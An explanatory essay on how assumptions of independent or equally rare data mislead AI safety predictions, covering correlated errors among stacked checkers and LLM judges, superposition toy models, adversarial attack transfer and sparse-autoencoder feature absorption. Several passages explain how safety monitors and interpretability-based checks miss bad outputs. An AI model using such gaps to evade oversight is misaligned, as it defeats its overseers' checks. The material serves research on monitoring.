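# How assumptions about data distribution in theory papers mislead safety predictions

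## How an assumption about data becomes a safety prediction

A distributional assumption is a premise about how the data in a mathematical argument arise, such as how often each kind of example occurs, whether one example carries information about another, and whether conditions stay the same over time. AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, uses these assumptions throughout. Theorists need them to work out how a neural network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition), what happens when training maximises an imperfect score instead of what the designer wants (a proxy reward), and why a system that behaved well in training may competently pursue some other goal afterwards (goal misgeneralisation). Real data seldom satisfy the assumptions exactly, and the mismatch can leave a conclusion unchanged or reverse it.

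### The terms

A distribution is the set of values a quantity can take, together with the probability of each. For example, each face of a fair die has a probability of one sixth. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(A given B) = P(A), or equivalently P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Dice thrown on separate tables are independent. Two pupils who learned from the same faulty textbook tend to make the same mistakes, so their mistakes are not independent.

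Draws are identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution, as a hundred throws of the same die do. Switching to a loaded die after the fiftieth throw would break this condition. Data that are also independent are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Consecutive sentences from a newspaper article are not i.i.d., because once one sentence mentions Paris, later ones are more likely to mention it too.

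A sequence is stationary when its statistics do not depend on where in the sequence one measures them. Traffic to a growing website, for example, is not stationary. Stationarity is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. If a coin starts with a fair toss and then repeats its previous result nine times in ten, every toss has an even chance of heads, so the sequence is stationary. But the tosses are not independent, because each one makes the next highly predictable. *Underlying Assumptions*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar list of assumptions for any measurement process: random drawings, from a fixed distribution, with a fixed location and fixed variation. It treats these as testable, and a fitted model is inadequate if its residual errors violate any of the four.

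Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow each other along a straight line. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which means they tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Independent quantities have zero correlation, but dependent quantities can too. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then X and X² have zero correlation even though X determines X².

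A quantity is sparse when it is zero most of the time, as the count of the word "volcano" is in nearly every email.

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a threshold x falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−tx), with t greater than zero. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than every such exponential. Adult height is light-tailed, and nobody is twice as tall as the average, whereas wealth is heavy-tailed, and some people own many thousands of times the average. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, doubling the threshold from two standard deviations above the mean to four divides the probability of exceeding it by about 700. For the heavy-tailed distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x², doubling the threshold always divides the probability by four, however high the threshold is.

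### Three checkers

Suppose a company runs every output of an AI system through three automatic checkers and blocks the output if any checker flags it. Each checker misses 10% of bad outputs. How many bad outputs get through?

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of 1,000 unsafe outputs. The first checker misses 100. If the misses are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100 and the third misses 1 of those 10, so 0.1% get through. If all three always miss the same outputs, the second and third catch none of the 100, so 10% get through. Testing each checker separately would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

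Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that on a fraction r of bad outputs the three checkers give the same verdict, which is wrong one time in ten, and that on the rest they err independently at the same rate. The share of bad outputs that all three miss is then 0.1r + 0.001(1 − r), and r is also the correlation between any two checkers' misses. At r = 0.1, a correlation many people would ignore, all three miss 1.09% of bad outputs, about eleven times the 0.1% expected if they always erred independently.

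Three checkers can be uncorrelated in every pair and still miss more of the same outputs than independence predicts. Suppose each checker misses 100 of 1,000 bad outputs, and any two have exactly 10 misses in common, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Those 10 can be the same outputs for every pair. Then 10 bad outputs get past all three checkers, while a calculation that assumes independence predicts one.

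Developers already use language models in roughly this way, as judges of other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, so they erred about as often as the imaginary checkers. When one erred, another erred 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap comes from questions that are hard for every strong model. Adjusting for this in a larger group of six such judges lowered the average correlation from about 0.47 to 0.28.

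Using better checkers does not obviously help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed in their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

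### Where the condition drops out

The checkers example shows how an assumption usually becomes a safety prediction. The theorem is that if the checkers' misses are independent, their joint miss rate equals the product of their separate miss rates. The prediction is that 0.1% of this company's bad outputs will get through. The theorem is true however the checkers behave, but the prediction also requires that these particular checkers' misses be independent. People usually forget this condition when they move from the theorem to the prediction.

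In economics, *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) uses the word "chameleon" for a model whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it anyway, without enough criticism. An earlier version, quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014), describes how this happens. An author, Q, derives a result X from certain assumptions, and others cite the work as "Q shows that X". This shorthand is harmless as long as everyone remembers the assumptions, but some readers begin to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. If a sceptic then questions the assumptions, defenders answer that all models have unrealistic ones, or that X stands until data refute it.

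Software engineers have based safety predictions on an assumption of independence. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability falls roughly as the N-th power of a single version's. Advocates concluded from this formula that each version could be less reliable than a lone program would have to be, and that agreement between two versions could replace checking the answers by hand. One suggestion was to buy the software by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was flying with two separately written programs in its slat and flap controls.

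Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether radar echoes warrant launching an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independence would predict fewer than 130. The students made related mistakes without copying because they found the same things difficult. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one tested for an angle of zero but forgot the angle of 180 degrees.

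Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned only one application. It showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts under the assumption of independent failures, not that the method fails.

### How a conclusion can change

When relaxing an assumption changes a conclusion, the predicted effect gets larger or smaller, the effect reverses, or the conclusion becomes about something else.

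In the checkers example, going from 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold error, but it doesn't reverse the advice to add checkers, since under this blocking rule another checker can only catch more bad outputs or leave the number unchanged. For panels of judges, a common correction is to use the effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Hossain and colleagues measured ρ at about 0.21 for a panel of ten, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. An error in size can still change a decision that depends on a threshold. On one category of question, 28% of their simulated comparisons between two sets of answers were statistically significant when each vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each question did. On mathematics questions, the figure was at most 2%.

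An assumption about whether failures are independent can reverse a conclusion about which system is safer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with a stack of ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 0.0000000001, which makes the stack a hundred million times safer than the single safeguard. If their failures coincide perfectly, the stack fails 10% of the time and the single safeguard is ten times safer. Choosing between the two therefore requires first knowing how correlated the failures are.

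Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but milder dependence has also made a majority vote do worse than its best member in practice, when independence predicted the opposite. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families vote on three sets of 1,000 language-reasoning questions. On one set, a simulation that kept each judge's actual error pattern but made the votes independent gave the majority a score of about 92%, compared with 84.2% for the best single judge. The real majority scored 77.7%. Picking the best judge after seeing the scores slightly overstates how good it is, but this is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point gap. The best judge also beat the majority by 2.5 points on a second set and tied with it on the third.

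Some disappointing panels fail to improve on a single model but don't clearly do worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model trading forecasts reached 67.6% accuracy (±5.2 points), against 70.2% for one copy alone. The difference is too small to call a loss, but using ten copies brought no benefit. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

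In the remaining case, a change of subject, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to what we want to predict. This is harder to notice because no number turns out to be wrong. Suppose the three checkers are independent on the kinds of output in the company's test set, and the 0.1% figure is correct there. If users then start asking for something new, the figure still holds for the old outputs, and more testing on those will only make it more precise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises this difficulty about Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to derive quantitative safety guarantees from a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. Those guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model. Dung and Mai similarly caution that a formal definition of safety may be so narrow that a system satisfies it and still causes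 a catastrophe.

### Why theorists simplify

The simplest reason to assume independence is that it makes the math manageable. Describing every combination of misses among ten checkers takes 1,023 separate probabilities. If the checkers miss independently, it takes only ten, one for each checker, and a person can do the calculation by hand.

Simplifying also isolates a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* traces this practice to Galileo and gives examples such as frictionless planes and isolated populations. On a frictionless plane, a ball's motion is due to the slope. Similarly, if a theorist assumes that every feature of the data is equally rare, any pattern in the result must come from something other than differences in rarity.

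A researcher who builds artificial data also knows what is in them and can check whether a method finds it. Nobody has a comparable list of the concepts a commercial language model ought to contain. Hossain and colleagues used this advantage when they reversed up to 20% of the reference labels, choosing cases where a vulnerable group of judges already leaned the wrong way. Because they knew which labels they had reversed, they could see that the panel's majority decisions were getting worse while the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By the usual formula, the panel had become more independent, so without knowing the correct labels, they would have seen an apparent improvement.

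The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports philosopher Ronald Laymon's condition for carrying a result over from a simplified case to a real one: the closer the real system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. The checkers meet this condition, since the leak shrinks towards 0.1% as the correlation shrinks towards zero. Some systems in physics don't meet it, because they behave differently at the limit from how they behave anywhere near it. Philosophers disagree about how much of this checking a modeller must do. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) argues that the standard account of how to undo a simplification is itself too idealised, and that scientists have looser procedures which can still justify using a model.

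Theorists often state their assumptions openly. Dung and Mai give the independence assumption in the same sentence as their tiny probability, so the fault lies with readers who quote the number without it. There is also a case for keeping odd assumptions until data contradict them. In *Chameleon models in economics*, Hatcher and Minford (2023) replied to Pfleiderer that economists should test a model rigorously against evidence rather than reject it in advance for its unrealistic premises.

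In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom. Independence can be easy to refute. A thousand bad outputs would probably be enough to show that three checkers with a correlation of 0.1 don't fail independently, because about eleven would get past all three instead of the expected one. But confirming that ten safeguards fail together only once in ten billion times would take tens of billions of trials.

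## Superposition models with independent, equally rare features

A language model can refer to far more people, places and ideas than its activation vectors have entries, which is typically a few thousand. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each feature (a property of the input, such as "is in French") has its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, took their standard picture of these overlaps from a small model in which features are independent and equally rare. In that picture, overlap is harmful and a network has to limit it. When features are correlated, as words in real text are, some of the overlap helps.

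### The toy model of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover it. Each input x is a list of d features. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get m numbers, with m smaller than d, and reconstructs the input as

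x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. The vector b holds one adjustable offset, or bias, per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, weighted by each feature's importance. The model allows a different S for each feature, but the researchers mostly used the same S for all of them, an assumption called uniform sparsity.

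The rarity of the features affects which ones the network stores and how it arranges them. When a network has two dimensions to represent five features of differing importance, and the features are nearly always active, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

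Elhage and colleagues then made all features equally important too. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the feature directions grouped into regular shapes (polytopes): opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The mathematics resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere. Identical features "repel" equally, so the solutions are symmetrical.

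The researchers suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and partly a quirk of the toy model. They also expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform. When they made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the shape first stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution abruptly dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

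### Why independent features produce noise

Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal from the feature itself. The sum is the interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ.

If the features are uncorrelated, the interference is uncorrelated with xᵢ, the feature being read, because their covariance is a sum of terms (wᵢ·wⱼ) Cov(xⱼ, xᵢ), all of which are zero. The interference only adds variance, equal to the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² Var(xⱼ), and the way to reduce that variance is to make the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ smaller.

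The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the overlaps between feature directions. For d features represented by directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, or an average of (d − m)/m per feature. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that average is at least 9. If all features have equal variance, interference in the average readout then has at least nine times the variance of the signal.

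The ReLU lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions when features are rare. For example, three feature directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, with an overlap of −½ between each pair. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the raw readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, although it shrinks real signals too. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

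The filter therefore depends on features seldom being active together. In the survey's simplest example, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the readout fails only when both are active. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, the readout fails on one input in 10,000. If they are always active together, it fails on one in 100, and the network never recovers either feature.

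### How correlation makes interference useful

Suppose two features always have the same value, x, and the network has one dimension for both. If both have a weight of 1/√2, the hidden number is √2·x and each readout is exactly x, with no ReLU needed. Half of each readout comes from the feature's own signal and half from the other feature's interference, so without the interference each readout would be x/2. Pointing the features in opposite directions would store nothing, because they would cancel.

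*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which uses the covariance matrix, a record of how each pair of features varies together. The rank of this matrix is the number of separate directions in which the data vary, so it is one for the two identical features. The general version assumes that the rank is at most m, that each feature's average has been subtracted, and that the model has no ReLU.

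The data then lie in a flat subspace of at most m dimensions. The best linear network makes WᵀW the projection onto the m directions of greatest variance, which are the top principal components. Projecting a point that is already in the subspace leaves it where it is, so the reconstruction of feature i equals xᵢ. Since signal plus interference equals xᵢ, and the signal is ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ, the interference must be

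(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

When features are correlated, interference can be a fixed multiple of the feature itself. For a projection onto m dimensions, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared lengths average 0.1, so interference supplies about nine tenths of a typical readout in this case. With the same numbers of features and dimensions but uncorrelated features, interference is mostly noise.

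Real data meet the rank condition only approximately. The projection loses the variance outside the top m components, and the resulting error can raise a readout when the feature is absent. A ReLU can still help remove this error.

Elhage and colleagues had already tried correlated features. In each correlated pair, either both features were active or both were zero, but their values when active were independent. Training placed the two features at right angles when there were enough dimensions and side by side when there weren't. With even fewer dimensions, it merged each pair into one direction. They also noted that correlated features interfered positively more readily than negatively.

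Their set-up still hid the larger effect because all of its principal components carry significant variance, as Prieto and colleagues point out. When the pair of features is rarely active, about seven eighths of its variance lies in their sum and an eighth in their difference. A network that keeps only the sum loses the distinction between them, so this looks like a collapse. Large groups of words behave differently because many words share a few patterns of co-occurrence and can still keep distinct positions.

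### A test on words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues used words as features so that the correlations would be realistic and the true features would still be known. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after discarding common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of these words appear. They had about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation, and used the same kind of network as in 2022.

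With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of about length one for every stored feature, so the squared weights add up to about d, the number of features. For a projection they add up to m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words stored in 200 dimensions, the sum would be about 10,000 with filtering and 200 with a projection, so weight decay favours the projection, especially when the bottleneck is tight.

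January appears in the same passages as February and December more often than with August, and the top two principal components of the raw month data trace a circle. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the columns of W for the months traced the same circle. A decoder without a ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of their variance, even though their directions overlapped. Words such as "Christmas" lay near the months they occur with, so "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". When a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled.

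Interference from other words can help a network reconstruct a word as well as hinder it. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was near zero when each word appeared alone and above 0.5 on real passages. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

This reverses the old conclusion about the effect of interference, but only for some features and contexts. A passage can contain words associated with the Beatles without naming the band, and interference then pushes the readout towards a false positive. The ReLU and a negative bias suppress this false positive, much as in the 2022 model. At a threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words in one 800-dimensional network, but another 4,073, most of the words the network represented, still needed a nonlinear decoder to filter out interference.

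Relying on context also makes the readout less accurate when the context is unusual. "Christmas" on its own produced a readout of 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. The projection reflects correlations in the training data, so interference matches the signal less well on inputs with different correlations.

The Wikipedia experiment relaxes two assumptions at once, because real words are correlated and also differ in frequency. A smaller experiment by Prieto and colleagues separates the two. They generated 12 equally common features with correlations arranged in a circle, and varied the number of dimensions. Below six dimensions, the ReLU network reproduced the circle. From six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, as in 2022, and at twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Correlation can therefore produce the new geometry without unequal frequencies, but only when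 dimensions are scarce.

There is less evidence from outside these autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their own input). Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, to report which words had appeared so far in a text. It developed similar clusters and a circle of months. Autoencoders trained on a different collection of web text also produced the clusters and a circle for the days of the week. Other researchers had found clusters and circles in large language models, which fits the theory but doesn't establish that interference improves the readouts there. Prieto and colleagues also don't have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

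### Finding, editing and attacking features

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition partly because of safety. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they might be able to show that it contains no mechanism for behavior such as deliberate deception. The old picture suggests looking for separate directions that are each rarely active and whose overlaps are only a nuisance. Sparse autoencoders search for roughly this kind of direction, and correlated concepts cause problems for them, as the next section describes. Shi and colleagues note that a method that looks for a separate direction for each of several correlated properties may treat their merging as a failure, even where the merging helps reconstruction.

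A feature's sensible position is also weak evidence that the network represents it well. In the Wikipedia experiment, words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by meaning. A researcher might see a chemistry term among other chemistry terms and conclude that the network represents it accurately, when the network has only captured the general subject.

The shape of a network's features also doesn't show whether the network uses that shape to compute. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 113, using data in which no two inputs were correlated. This network also arranged its features in circles, but it used them to compute its answers, and removing the directions that encoded the circles cut accuracy from 100% to 3%. The months, by contrast, formed a circle simply because of which words occur together.

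Treating interference as noise could also mislead researchers who edit networks. In the bag-of-words network, deleting "December" would weaken "Christmas" in the passages where the two belong together. A researcher who assumed interference was noise would expect the deletion to disturb other features slightly at worst, and would expect removing the overlaps to improve the network. Prieto and colleagues did not test such edits, although they list knowledge editing among the uses that depend on feature geometry. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the connections that superposition creates between features as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, rather than its behaviour on one example. If some of those connections help the model, researchers cannot discard them all as noise.

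The 2022 model's vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, also more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace this to another assumption about the data. A negative bias can filter out interference only while the total stays within bounds, and an attacker can choose an input that pushes it out of bounds. Suppose 900 features each overlap a target by 0.03, with random signs, and each is active at 0.1. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.09. An attacker who picks the sign of every activation can make them add up to 2.7.

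Correlations between features affect whether an attack on one network works on another. If all features were independent and identical, nothing would lead two networks to overlap the same ones, and an attack that exploits one network's overlaps would seldom work on the other. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that correlations in the input constrain how features are arranged, so networks trained on similar data develop similar weaknesses. In their synthetic classification task, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. The attacks found by a standard search were also close to those predicted from the feature arrangement, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

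Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers, mostly ones where they had inserted a narrow layer before the output. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, so removing it would not guarantee safety from attack.

### When equal frequencies are a harmless assumption

Assuming that features are equally rare can be harmless or decisive, depending on the amount of superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the 2022 model to study why larger language models make smaller errors. In real models, the loss (the error that training minimises) falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to 1/mᵃ for a network of width m and some exponent a.

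Liu and colleagues kept the features independent but made some more frequent than others, testing three ways for frequency to fall with a feature's rank. They used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, and controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network stores only the most frequent features, with little overlap. A reversed version that pushed every direction towards length one produced strong superposition, in which the network stores all the features and they overlap.

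| How frequency falls with rank | Loss under weak superposition | Fitted exponent under strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| As a power law, 1/rank^1.2 | Power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Exponentially | Not a power law | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| In a straight line | Not a power law | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

Under weak superposition, the loss comes almost entirely from the features the network leaves out, and is proportional to their total frequency. If frequency falls as 1/rank^α, with α above 1 and far more features than dimensions, that total shrinks as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the number of dimensions. At α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by about 13%. If all 10,240 features were equally frequent, going from 100 dimensions to 200 would let the network represent only 100 more of them and cut the loss by about 1%. Someone who assumed equal frequencies would conclude that widening the network does little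 to reduce the loss.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. When many directions share m dimensions and spread out as well as they can, their squared overlaps are about 1/m, however often each feature occurs. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss, and assuming equal frequencies gives the right exponent. This assumption fails when frequencies are very unequal. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the exponent was about the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so frequencies begin to matter again at around α = 1.5. They observed this rule but did not fully derive it.

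*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that, without superposition, the exponents for the speed of learning depend on the data's statistics.

Real language models appear to be in the strong regime. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, and squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m. The fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1, but wider models are usually deeper too, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. Shi and colleagues regard the connection as empirical and its mechanism as not yet established.

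The scaling result also assumes that features are independent. Liu and colleagues did not train the toy model on correlated features. They allow for correlation in their mathematical argument about language models, where "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which pulls their directions together, but they treat this effect as constant across widths.

Weight decay is one case where that could matter. It reduced superposition in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but in those of Prieto and colleagues it encouraged the kind in which correlated words share directions. This is probably because a network that must keep its weights small has to drop independent features but can store correlated ones together with small weights. Liu and colleagues' measure could miss this second kind of storage because it counts a feature as represented only if its vector is longer than 0.5. In an ideal projection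 of 10,000 words onto 200 dimensions, the typical length is about 0.14.

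## Sparse autoencoders, correlated concepts and changing text

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers try to recover one from the model's activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers interpret as concepts. The standard training objective has no term for concepts that tend to occur together, or for the text that came before a token. An SAE limited to too few directions per activation blends correlated concepts, and one that processes each token separately tends to represent individual words better than the passage they belong to.

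### What an SAE computes

An activation x in a small language model such as Google's Gemma-2-2B is a list of 2,304 numbers. From it the SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The vector a has many more entries than x, often 16,000 or more in total, and σ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each entry is a latent with its own direction, which is a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "feature" for the concepts in the language model and "latent" for what the SAE finds, because the two don't always match.

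Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(a)

R is usually the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and a larger λ penalizes active latents more. Some designs fix the number of active latents instead. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents for each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps K per token on average over a batch, so one token can have more than another. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Whoever trains an SAE must choose it, either directly or through λ.

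To detect that a model is using a dangerous concept, safety researchers need a latent that is active when the concept is. Showing that the model isn't using one is harder, because the concept could be missing from the list of latents, spread over several of them, or included in a latent with a harmless-sounding label.

SAEs can also help with training data. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used them to look for qualities that raters accidentally reward in Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers. They concede that supervised methods may work just as well for harms that are already known and measurable. SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, but there are no labels for those concepts to check the SAE against.

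A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true factors, apart from their order and scale. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary SAEs are not identifiable without further assumptions. One latent may therefore combine several concepts.

### Correlated concepts on a tight budget

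Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five orthogonal features. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of the first feature was negative.

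The amount of mixing changed with the correlation, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and there was no mixing at zero correlation. Mixing also increased as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. In this model, the correlation and the slightly low L0 caused harm only in combination.

A smaller case from their proof shows why mixing features lowers reconstruction error. Take two features at right angles, each with a value of 1 when active. On 40% of inputs only the first is active, on 40% both are, and on the rest neither is. The SAE may use only one latent per input. If that latent points along the first feature, the squared error is 0 when the feature is alone and 1 when both are active, which averages 0.4 over all inputs. Turning the latent about 32 degrees towards the second feature changes these errors to 0.28 and 0.11 and lowers the average to 0.15, but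 the latent then matches neither concept.

The proof covers SAEs without the offsets b_enc and b_dec. For these SAEs, mixing two features lowers the loss whenever the features sometimes occur together, even if they are statistically independent. Too few latents can therefore cause mixing even without correlation, although the trained five-feature SAEs, which had offsets, did not show this effect.

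Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried 50 features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. An L0 of 18 left many latents correct, but an L0 of 5 damaged every one. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which would rank the correct SAE below the damaged one. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully repair the damage. An SAE that began at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong latents, while one that began at 20 and moved down recovered the features.

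Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest judging it indirectly, by the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions, which should be higher when latents have absorbed parts of the same features. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks, each of which involves predicting a labelled property of a text from a few latents. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

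The measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. For another, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single right value. The measure also counts overlap between directions as a fault, but in Prieto and colleagues' networks, correlated words had overlapping directions because this helped reconstruction.

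Mixed latents cause problems when steering a model by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", because texts about one seldom mention the other. Steering with it would then also push the model away from Harry Potter, which may not correspond to any meaningful state. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains why steering with SAEs has had disappointing results, but did not test this.

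Correlated concepts can still be recovered in principle. Joshi and colleagues train on the difference between the activations of two texts, such as descriptions of a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one. Subtraction removes the concepts the texts share, here the round shape and the frame. They prove that their method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, even when those concepts are statistically dependent. Instead of independence, they require that for any two varying concepts, some pairs of texts change the first without the second, and others change the second without the first.

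The proof also requires that the model encode concepts linearly, that there be no more varying concepts than dimensions, and that the sparsity limit equal the true average number of concepts that change. A researcher who uses the method therefore still has to find the right L0.

### Absorption and hedging

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, can happen when one concept always appears with another. Suppose a model has a feature for weapons and another for nerve agents, and every text about nerve agents activates both. An accurate SAE would use two latents on such a text, but an SAE can use only one if it adds the weapons direction to the nerve-agent latent and leaves the weapons latent off. This improves sparsity, and the reconstruction can be just as good. The weapons latent still activates on texts about rifles and tanks, so a researcher who tests it on those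 will trust it, but a monitor that relies only on that latent will miss the nerve agents.

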